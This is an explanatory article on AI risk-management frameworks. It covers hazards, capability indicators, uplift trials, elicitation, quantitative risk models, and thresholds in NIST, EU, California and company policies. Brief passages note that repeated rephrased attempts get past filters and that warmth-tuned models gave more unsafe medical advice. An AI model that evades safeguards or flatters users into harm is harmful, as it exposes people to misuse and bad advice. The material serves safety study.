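# How risk-management frameworks turn generative AI hazards into measurable indicators

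## What are hazards, risks and indicators?

Generative AI systems learn patterns from existing data and use them to produce text, images, computer code and other content. The best known are large language models, which answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Most uses of these models are harmless or useful, but some of the same abilities could help someone write malware or grow a pathogen. Companies, governments and standards bodies have therefore written risk-management frameworks, which set out the dangers a developer must watch for, how to test for them, and what to do when a danger grows. Much of the vocabulary comes from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where "hazard" and "risk" have separate meanings, although people use them interchangeably in everyday speech.

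### Hazard, capability, harm and risk

Suppose a student tells a language model that a cell culture keeps dying and uploads a photograph, and the model lists the most likely causes and what to try next. This skill at troubleshooting laboratory protocols is a capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis of research to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them in specific conditions. The conditions matter because a model may do well with a clear photograph and a patient user and badly without them.

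The same skill is also a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm, because someone trying to grow a dangerous virus also runs into failed experiments and could ask the model much the same questions. The harm is the illness and death that follow if an attacker releases the virus. Risk is the likelihood of that harm combined with its severity.

Risk therefore depends not only on what the model can do but also on how many people want to make such a virus, whether they can get materials and equipment, and whether the model refuses to help them. Two developers could release equally capable models, one behind strict filters and the other as a file that anyone can download and modify. The hazard would be the same, but the risk would differ. Risk also depends on what help is already available. Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" for the amount that a release adds to the risk from existing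 models and other technologies.

The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. A 10% yearly chance of a $50 million loss gives an expected loss of $5 million a year. So does a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a $500 billion loss. Although the expected losses are equal, the smaller loss will probably occur within a decade or two, while the larger one may not occur for thousands of years, though it could occur next month.

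### Why a proxy is needed

People usually learn how often something goes wrong by counting failures. For aviation, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the US regulator's limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Engineers can work towards such a figure because they can test parts to destruction and record failures across a large fleet over decades.

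Nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted catastrophes, and a short period without one reveals little about how likely they are. If ten years pass without a catastrophe and the yearly chance stays constant, we can rule out only yearly chances above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. Assuming a constant chance is generous, since developers replace their models every few months. Experts can estimate the probability instead, but in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may yield only a very broad plausible range.

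Developers therefore measure something else. A proxy is a quantity that people can measure and that stands in for one they cannot, and an indicator is a measurable signal that serves as a proxy for risk. The model's score on a set of troubleshooting questions is an indicator in this sense. (Campos and colleagues pair such key risk indicators with key control indicators, which track how well safeguards work.)

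A proxy's usefulness depends on how closely it tracks the thing it replaces. A model with a high troubleshooting score contributes to an epidemic only if a malicious user gets the right advice out of it, understands that advice, carries it out by hand with real materials, and succeeds at everything else an attack requires. Raman and colleagues call model capability an imperfect proxy for risk, and the available measurements differ mainly in how many of these steps they leave out.

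### From test questions to real use

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring, are the cheapest measurements. Many use multiple-choice questions, which a computer can mark in minutes, so developers can repeat them throughout training and compare models. The question format affects the score because some formats are easier to guess. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, but one that guesses which statements in a list of five are correct will get them all right about 3% of the time. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) drew on biology tests in both formats. LAB-Bench has one correct option per question, while the Virology Capabilities Test allows several.

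The Virology Capabilities Test is close to the laboratory helper example because it compares models with human experts at troubleshooting virology methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper that introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, places it one step nearer the laboratory than tests of knowledge, though it still tests written answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can reach correct multiple-choice answers through shortcuts, and that a benchmark stops being informative once many models score near the top (saturation). A low score on a well-made test gives some reassurance, while a high score shows that the model has the knowledge but not whether anyone could use it.

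Open-ended questions have no list of options, so the model has to produce the answer itself. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by a non-profit evaluation group, reports that developers have worked with biologists to write such questions and compared the models' long answers with those of experts. This format is closer to how a person would consult a model. It also takes more work, because someone has to write a marking scheme, and competent graders can disagree about whether a partly correct protocol would work.

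Agent tasks test a model that acts as well as advises, working through a job in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment and responding to the results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that agents did better than the median human expert on tasks that included designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. Unlike a quiz, such tasks provide evidence of how well a model completes whole pieces of work, including recovering from mistakes. But they are limited to what can be done on a computer, which matters little for cyberattacks but excludes the hands-on laboratory work in biology.

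All these tests check for dangers that somebody thought of in advance. Expert red-teaming is more exploratory. Specialists act as adversaries and search for harmful uses or ways around the safeguards, changing their approach as they learn how the model responds. A virologist might notice that the laboratory helper gives poor textbook answers but is very good at reading photographs of failed experiments. However, the results are hard to compare. Bengio and colleagues note that results vary with who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. They add that a team's failure to find a problem does not mean the risk is low.

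### Measuring people with and without the model

None of these methods measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task, or at a safe stand-in for one, with the model than without it. In an uplift trial, researchers give one group the model and another group a baseline such as ordinary internet access, then compare the results. *BioTIER* describes such studies as direct tests of the threat that the safeguards are meant to address.

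Two trials from early 2026 show how much the effect of AI help depends on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift* recruited 57 people without a biology background for work done entirely on a computer. Those with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received goals but no instructions or training in the techniques, and had to work out for themselves which materials to request. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks at the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of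 a kind that laboratories use to carry genes. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so.

These data do not prove that the models were useless. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have been a large hindrance or a large benefit. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, but that range also includes no effect. The AI group also got further before failing, with a larger share of its members completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The best reading is a modest benefit of uncertain size, from models that newer ones have since overtaken. Even so, the result is far enough from the fourfold gain on the computer-based test that such scores should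 not be treated as forecasts of what people will manage by hand.

Trials on this scale are unusual. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers, and the two earlier laboratory trials in its table had eight and ten participants. Developers with a release date to meet often run smaller trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3, to plan on paper how to reconstruct a virus. This comparison suits the question of marginal risk, which is the risk Beam would add when Kimi K3 is already available. But Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant, and that a paper plan does not capture laboratory skill, troubleshooting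 or access to materials.

After a model's release, its developer can monitor real use by searching its records for attempted misuse, and outside bodies can collect incident reports. Campos and colleagues expect indicators based on such monitoring to track real-world harm more directly than test scores do. Monitoring can also detect problems that tests miss. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models that developers had adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores barely changed.

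This is probably the best evidence for frequent, limited harms, but it may come too late to prevent a catastrophe. It is also incomplete, because a developer cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded and run on their own machines.

### Elicitation

A test result also depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They can, for instance, improve the prompts, supply tools, train the model further on similar tasks (fine-tuning) or allow more attempts. If a model solves a task in 10% of independent attempts, allowing ten attempts raises the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Which figure to report depends on whether an attacker could try ten times and recognise the attempt that worked.

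For this reason, Campos and colleagues want evaluations to produce an upper estimate of what the model can do, using at least as much elicitation as a real attacker would. Weaker elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Elicitation includes giving the model extra computation while it answers, and can include switching off safeguards, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could do the task. The models in the trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, ran without their usual safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content.

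The results of an uplift trial depend partly on how well its users can elicit useful answers from the model. Participants in the laboratory trial got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA the models often gave them wrong sequences and wrong materials. An expert might have caught those errors or asked better questions. Some of the biology novices in *LLM Novice Uplift*, by contrast, had experience in evaluating language models or writing prompts for them, which may account for part of their larger gain. A trial with untrained users estimates what such users would get from the model today, and it can understate what a determined person would get after months of practice.

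### How frameworks came to need thresholds

To determine when a high indicator reading calls for action, a framework needs a threshold, a level set in advance at which some action is required. AI companies began voluntarily publishing policies with such thresholds in September 2023. By the following spring, three developers had published detailed ones: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

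The idea spread with the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in the United States, Mistral AI in France, Naver in South Korea and Zhipu AI in China. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary and apply to "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. Raman and colleagues describe a parallel pledge at the same summit, in which 27 nations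 and the European Union announced that they would work on their own thresholds.

Compliance was uneven. Four more companies had joined the original 16 by December 2025, when METR counted twelve published policies. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published no safety framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

The commitments let companies define a threshold by a model's capabilities, its safeguards, its setting of use or its estimated risk, on the condition that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A limit on risk itself, such as a maximum yearly probability of a deadly attack, would be closest to the promise about intolerable risk, but setting one runs into the estimation problem that Raman and colleagues describe. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison use capability thresholds, which describe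 in words a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. For the laboratory helper, that might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. To check whether a model has reached that level, a developer can pick an indicative threshold, a test score that it will treat as a warning, such as matching human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test.

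## How does a feared harm become a number with a threshold?

A threshold such as "as good as human experts" is easy to understand, but it doesn't specify how much harm a model just below that level might do. Campos and colleagues propose that a developer instead start by deciding how much risk is acceptable, then work out the test score at which a model would exceed that risk and how good the safeguards would have to be by then.

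### From risk tolerance to test score

Risk tolerance is the level of risk that a developer or a society has decided not to exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to state it as an expected loss over a period, such as dollars of damage per year. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a limit on the probability of a described event, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set tolerances, as aviation regulators do, and that developers should set and document their own in the meantime. When they wrote, in early 2025, no developer had done so explicitly.

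A developer can divide the overall risk tolerance among different dangers. A company that wants its model to excel at programming might allot most of it to the risk of cyberattacks, which leaves less for other dangers.

The next step is to build a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a hazard leads to harm, with a probability or size for each step where possible. Nuclear engineers use event trees, which start from a fault and trace its possible consequences, and fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For a cyberattack, the steps might run from a criminal group's decision to attack, through breaking in and installing malware, to the victim's losses.

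Some of these steps are already easy for attackers, while others are so hard that nearly everyone who tries them fails. A model raises the risk most when it helps with one of the hard steps, or bottlenecks, so the developer needs a task that tests for that help. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete before it raised a crime group's chance of deploying malware inside a large US company by 10 percentage points. The model's score on a set of tasks chosen this way is a key risk indicator, and its threshold is the score at which the experts expect the risk to exceed the tolerance.

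Each such threshold is paired with a minimum value for a key control indicator, which measures the safeguards. Campos and colleagues distinguish three types of control indicator. Containment indicators measure how hard the model is to steal. Deployment indicators track misuse, such as the number of conversations per month in which users get past the safeguards (jailbreaking). The third type measures assurance processes, which would provide positive evidence that a model able to cause harm will not do so. One candidate indicator is the share of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer, though no assurance process offered strong guarantees when Campos and colleagues wrote. A developer that cannot reach the required control level has to pause development until it can.

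Fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator threshold and the control indicator threshold determines the third. Campos and colleagues observe that, in practice, few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, and capability is the main thing a developer can adjust.

In one example with made-up figures, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, its developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The security levels rate how well a developer protects its model against increasingly skilled thieves. The example includes all the parts of the derivation, but it doesn't show the arithmetic that would connect the test score and security level to the chance of damage.

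### A worked example

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. All the figures in this example are invented.

Twenty criminal groups each attempt one attack a year on an electricity company. Without AI, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 billion, so the expected damage is 20 × 0.01 × $1 billion, or $200 million a year. The government has set a tolerance of $500 million a year for all such attacks, with or without AI.

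To succeed, a group must break into the company's network (50% manage it), write code that can take over the control equipment (4% of those who got in), and avoid detection for long enough to use it (50% of those who wrote the code). Multiplying these rates gives the 1% overall success rate. If a model made every break-in succeed, the overall rate would only double to 2%, and the expected damage of $400 million would still be within the tolerance. Writing the code is the bottleneck, so a model that raised the success rate of that step from 4% to 12% would raise the overall rate to 3%, and one that raised it to 40% would raise the overall rate to 10%.

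Expected damage reaches $500 million when 2.5% of attacks succeed, which corresponds to a 10% success rate at the code-writing step. The developer therefore asks experts how well a model would have to score on a set of control-system tasks to bring attackers to that 10% rate. If they answer 40%, that score becomes the threshold of the key risk indicator, and a model that scores below it needs no safeguards against this danger.

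Above the threshold, safeguards have to remove part of the success that the model adds. If *p* is the success rate with unrestricted access to the model and *c* is the share of the added success that safeguards remove, the condition is:

20 × $1 billion × [1% + (1 − *c*)(*p* − 1%)] ≤ $500 million

This simplifies to *c* ≥ 1 − 1.5% / (*p* − 1%), where 1.5% is the gap between the 1% baseline and the 2.5% the tolerance allows.

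| Success rate with the model | Expected yearly damage without safeguards | Added success that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $500 million | None |
| 3% | $600 million | 25% |
| 4% | $800 million | 50% |
| 10% | $2 billion | About 83% |

The developer can solve the same equation for any of its terms. If the best available safeguards remove half of the added success, the developer can't release a model that raises the success rate above 4%. If it releases the 10% model with those safeguards anyway, it has in effect accepted $1.1 billion of expected damage a year, regardless of the tolerance it has published.

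The answer is sensitive to assumptions unrelated to test scores. If the model also leads ten more groups to try, safeguards on the 3% model must remove 67% of the added success instead of 25%. The answer also depends on how the tolerance is defined. In this example, an average of $500 million a year allows about a 40% chance each year of at least one billion-dollar attack. A limit like the one in the Cybench example, a 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage, could not be met even without AI, because the twenty groups already have an 18% chance of at least one success. Such a limit would make sense here only if it applied to the damage that AI adds.

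The developer also needs to measure *c*, and the obvious control indicator, a filter's block rate, can mislead. If a filter blocks 83% of harmful requests, an attacker who rephrases the request and makes five independent attempts still has a 61% chance of getting through at least once, so the filter removes less than 83% of the added success.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

The link between a test score and an attacker's chance of success is the hardest part of the example to replace with real data. Even without AI, data on cyberattacks are poor. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a systematic review that found a serious lack of data on rare but costly attacks, partly because many victims do not disclose breaches and attackers do not publish their failures. Risk modellers therefore turn to expert judgement, as nuclear regulators have done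 for decades.

The usual way to collect experts' estimates is a Delphi study. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction. Experts make their own estimates, see what the others thought and why, and then revise. SaferAI, the non-profit behind the framework by Campos and colleagues, uses a variant in which the experts also talk to each other between rounds to clear up misunderstandings and bring out evidence. The organisers combine the final estimates mathematically instead of pressing for a consensus.

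Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this on a single step of an attack. In their scenario, a crime group sends targeted phishing emails to a large US company, installs malware on its systems, and steals data or money. The experts estimated only the chance that the group would succeed in creating and deploying the malware. Forecasters in another study had put that chance at 25% without AI.

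The researchers showed the experts five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty, measured by the fastest human team's time, which ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts had to assume it was the hardest one the group's model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise. Their estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that had saturated the benchmark.

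These figures come from very few people. Of twenty experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed on the fourth task, one that had taken the fastest human team about four hours. The final estimates were 55–60% in one group and 33% in the other. Members of the first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a model this capable. The second group thought that hacking exercises are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware involves many connected problems, and that few people know how to use a model well. If the tolerance had corresponded to a 50% success rate at this step, only the first group's estimates would have required safeguards.

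Murray and colleagues recognise that more exercises of the same kind would not settle that disagreement. They recommend measuring the steps of a risk model more directly, for example through uplift studies, so that experts rely less on judgement.

### From one step to a whole attack

In December 2025, SaferAI published a fuller version, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). It sets out a procedure for modelling whole attacks that should produce claims such as "a model that scores above this level gives us 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". A numerical prediction is useful partly because people can check it later. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses do not change, its makers know they have to look for the mistake, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is much harder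 to refute. Murray, Barrett and colleagues do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up through society over time, such as labour market disruption.

The companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It calculates risk as the number of attackers multiplied by attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. Its example without AI is ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, where criminals steal and encrypt a company's files and demand payment. It assumes ten groups that each make 200 attempts a year, a success rate of 6.4% and damage of about $0.8 million per success, which comes to about $102 million a year. As a check,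 the researchers calculated that each ten-member group would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which seemed plausible to them.

The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI changes these quantities, and nine agreed. In each round, every expert estimated the ransomware model's ten uncertain factors at five levels of AI capability, for a total of 50 estimates. For each one, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The capability levels came from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards.

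Some of the links between benchmark and attack are weak. No suitable test existed for ransom negotiation, so Cybench was used as a proxy because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well an attacker could encrypt the files. A high score on those tasks is little evidence of how well a criminal could negotiate.

The estimates are combined in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which others, with a probability distribution attached to each quantity. In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from the benchmark score to each step of the attack and to the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. The experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous one succeeded, so the probabilities can be multiplied. If either of two independent methods would be enough, the network adds their probabilities and subtracts the overlap. For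 example, methods that work 30% and 20% of the time give a 44% chance that at least one works.

Multiplying everyone's best guesses would hide how unsure they are. It would also tend to understate the average, because many of these quantities have a long upper tail. For example, an expert might think that 10 groups is most likely but that the number could be anywhere from 5 to 50. SaferAI's formula for such quantities counts the most likely value four times and each end of the range once, which gives an average of about 16.

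The researchers use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values to get a yearly loss, and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimated loss is. All the values in each round come from the same expert because someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed more often, and mixing experts would lose that connection.

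Human experts estimated AI's effect only for the ransomware scenario involving smaller businesses. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. They tested this substitute on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied through the model, so the human estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. *Scalable Delphi* cites research in which language models came close to the accuracy of human crowds on forecasting questions whose answers are now known. That is encouraging, but nobody knows the correct values for the risk estimates, so a gap between the human and simulated panels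 does not show which one is wrong.

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was lower for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The researchers suspect that these lower estimates are partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had and so left out the unlikely but very expensive outcomes.

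The ranges are more informative than the averages. For ransomware against smaller businesses, the simulated experts' estimates of yearly damage with the AI available at the time ran from $8.8 million at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th, a factor of about 200. The calculation assumes that attackers have full access to the model and that defenders do not improve, which would make the result too high, but the simulated experts seem to give low estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and they seem right given how wide the range is.

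### Should thresholds limit risk or capability?

If risk estimates are this uncertain, a developer might do better to rely on capability thresholds, which don't involve probabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares these with risk thresholds, which it defines as risk tolerances that feed into decisions. For example, a risk threshold might be that the chance of criminals using a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points.

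The case for risk thresholds is that they limit what people care about and can use the same units for different dangers. Without them, a company could set its capability thresholds for biology and hacking at levels that allow very different numbers of deaths, and nobody would notice. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing an inconvenient estimate. SaferAI's researchers add that a developer that never estimates risk cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce that risk, or whether they are sufficient.

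The main objection is that the estimates are unreliable and therefore easy to manipulate. A company that wants to release a model can choose favourable assumptions at each step and arrive at a low risk estimate that looks rigorous. Capability tests leave less room for this, although a developer can still choose easy tests or make little effort to draw out the model's full capabilities.

Other industries also have no agreed level of acceptable risk for AI companies to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Part of the difference comes from what each limit covers. US regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined,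 which left the total about the same. An AI company that sets a limit for each of several dangers also has to consider the total risk those limits allow.

Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which companies define risk thresholds, use them with risk models to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Risk estimates can carry more weight if they improve. Raman and colleagues similarly recommend combining several criteria, and point out that a capability threshold implies a risk tolerance even if nobody has written it down. They do not want companies to choose that tolerance alone, and cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts supported having third parties set the thresholds.

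SaferAI's results support this compromise for now. If a developer set its tolerance at $500 million a year, it could not tell from an estimate ranging from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion whether the risk exceeded it. The modelling is still useful for finding the steps that matter and for exposing disagreements like the one over the fourth Cybench task. A developer who skips the modelling still has to make the same judgements when choosing a capability threshold, but does so without disclosing them.

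### Margins of safety

Because of this uncertainty, Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds early, treating a "substantial" increase in risk as intolerable instead of waiting for a "severe" one. By "substantial" they mean more than merely detectable. If any detectable effect counted as a breach, developers would have a reason to run insensitive tests. A small effect should instead lead to more testing and stronger efforts on safeguards.

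For a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) will be public, they suggest a threshold well below human-expert level, perhaps halfway to it. The threshold is lower because anyone can fine-tune such a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back.

The margin can also come from how a developer reads its results. Raman and colleagues describe two tests, one that compares the average measured uplift with the threshold and a stricter one that uses the upper end of the confidence interval instead. If the interval includes the threshold, they want a larger study. In the invented example, the best estimate of attackers' success with a model might be 3%, with an interval from 2% to 6%. Safeguards would then have to remove 25% of the added success if the developer uses the best estimate, or 70% if it uses the upper end.

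For some intolerable risks, they go further and argue that the thresholds should not account for safeguards, because users can get around virtually all of them. In the worked example, this would mean setting *c* to zero, and no model that raised success above 2.5% could be released. This seems right for open-weight models, but it may be too strict for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where imperfect filters combined with monitoring can still stop some attackers. A wide margin will also hold back some models that would have done little harm.

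### Choosing a base case

Measuring an increase in risk requires a baseline. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Raman and colleagues propose a threshold at which a model is substantially more useful to an attacker than baseline sources such as internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals. A developer can also compare a new model with existing ones, as Reflection did with Beam, but Raman and colleagues warn that this can become a slippery slope. If ten models in a row each add 10% to the risk left by the one before, no single increase looks alarming, but the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high as it started.

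Koessler and colleagues see a similar problem when companies take their competitors' future models into account, because each could justify a reckless release by predicting that the others will be reckless too. They also want increases in risk stated in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

The choice of base case can determine whether a model needs safeguards. In the worked example, the $500 million tolerance covered all damage, so a model that raised attackers' success rate to 10% needed safeguards that removed 83% of the damage it added. If the tolerance covered only damage beyond what would occur without AI, the safeguards would need to remove 72%. If an existing model had already raised the success rate to 9%, a developer that used that model as the base case could say its own model added only $200 million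 a year and release it without safeguards, even though total expected damage would be $2 billion a year.

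## What do the main frameworks require to be measured?

Unlike the invented electricity example, none of the main frameworks derives its test scores from a risk tolerance. Some state how severe a harm must be to count, but set no maximum probability for it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

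Developers therefore have to make many of the measurement decisions themselves, and the frameworks differ in who wrote them and whether they are binding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes voluntary guidance, while the European Union and California impose legal duties. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), like OpenAI's document, are policies each company wrote for its own models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, have written a framework that other developers can adopt.

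| Framework | Dangers covered | Form of threshold | Who measures | When | What follows a crossing | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Generative AI Profile (2024) | Twelve, from weapons information to copyright | Each organisation sets its own | The organisation, with outside help suggested | Before release and regularly in use | The organisation decides | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter (2025) | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and others the developer finds | Measurable risk tiers that the developer defines | The developer and, with exceptions, independent evaluators | Throughout the model's life, with a full assessment before release | No release or continued use unless the risk is acceptable | Voluntary code, backed by binding duties in the AI Act |
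| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evasion of control | The developer's own | The developer, which must disclose its use of outside evaluators | Before release, and for internal use | Whatever the developer has published | Binding |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | "High" and "Critical" capability descriptions | OpenAI, with outside testers at its discretion | Before release, and in some cases during development | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) | Voluntary |
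| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Descriptions of capability or use | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases | A report every three to six months, plus updates for much more capable models | Planned safeguards, with a firm duty to delay only in limited cases | Voluntary |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Critical and tracked capability levels | Google, with outsiders where it sees fit | Before first release and after substantial changes | Safeguards and a decision on the remaining risk | Voluntary |
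| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) | Includes cyber, biological, persuasion and loss-of-control risks | Yellow lines and red lines | The developer | Throughout development and use | Tighter controls (yellow) or suspension (red) | Voluntary |

### Measurement without a pass mark

NIST's *Generative AI Profile*, published in July 2024 as AI 600-1, has the widest scope. Its twelve risks include help with CBRN weapons, confidently stated falsehoods, privacy violations, biased output and the environmental impact of computing. NIST suggests more than 200 actions to address them, grouped under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.

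The measurement actions mostly describe good testing practice. Organisations should use red-teaming to test whether a model can help with attacks on other computer systems. They should regularly check whether users can get around its safety measures, and search its training data for dangerous material such as CBRN information. They should not extrapolate from narrow or anecdotal tests. If they cannot measure a risk, they should record it and explain why, so that it stays in the assessment.

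One "govern" action in NIST's generative AI profile is to set minimum thresholds for approving a release. NIST lets each organisation choose the figures, and its general AI risk framework of 2023 also prescribes no risk tolerance. A clinic that uses a chatbot to book appointments and a company that trains frontier models can both follow the profile, so a single set of thresholds would make little sense.

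NIST has since worked on narrower questions. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which reached its second draft in January 2025, deals with people who deliberately use a model to cause harm. It recommends that developers describe the likely attackers, then measure how much the model adds to what they could already do. It has appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. A January 2026 draft covers automated benchmarks, including how to choose one that suits an evaluation's purpose, run it and report the results. This guidance should make scores easier to compare between developers, but it sets no score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

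### Legal duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", a class that depends largely on training compute. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks. The Act does not specify the tests, but the Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies much of the procedure. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Developers must also look for other risks.

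For each risk, the developer must gather evidence, evaluate the model, build a risk model and estimate the probability and severity of harm. This is close to SaferAI's proposed method, except that the estimate may be qualitative. The developer must also define measurable risk tiers based at least partly on capabilities, including a tier that the model has not yet reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin of safety. If it is not, the developer must act, for example by restricting, withholding or withdrawing the model.

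The Code sets stricter requirements for the quality of the tests than for their results. Evaluators must try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as realistic attackers would, and their methods must be valid and reproducible. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. But the developer still defines the tiers. METR (2025) has published a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, drawn mainly from this chapter, that mixes example wording with placeholder sections. A company that copied this structure would still have to make the main decisions.

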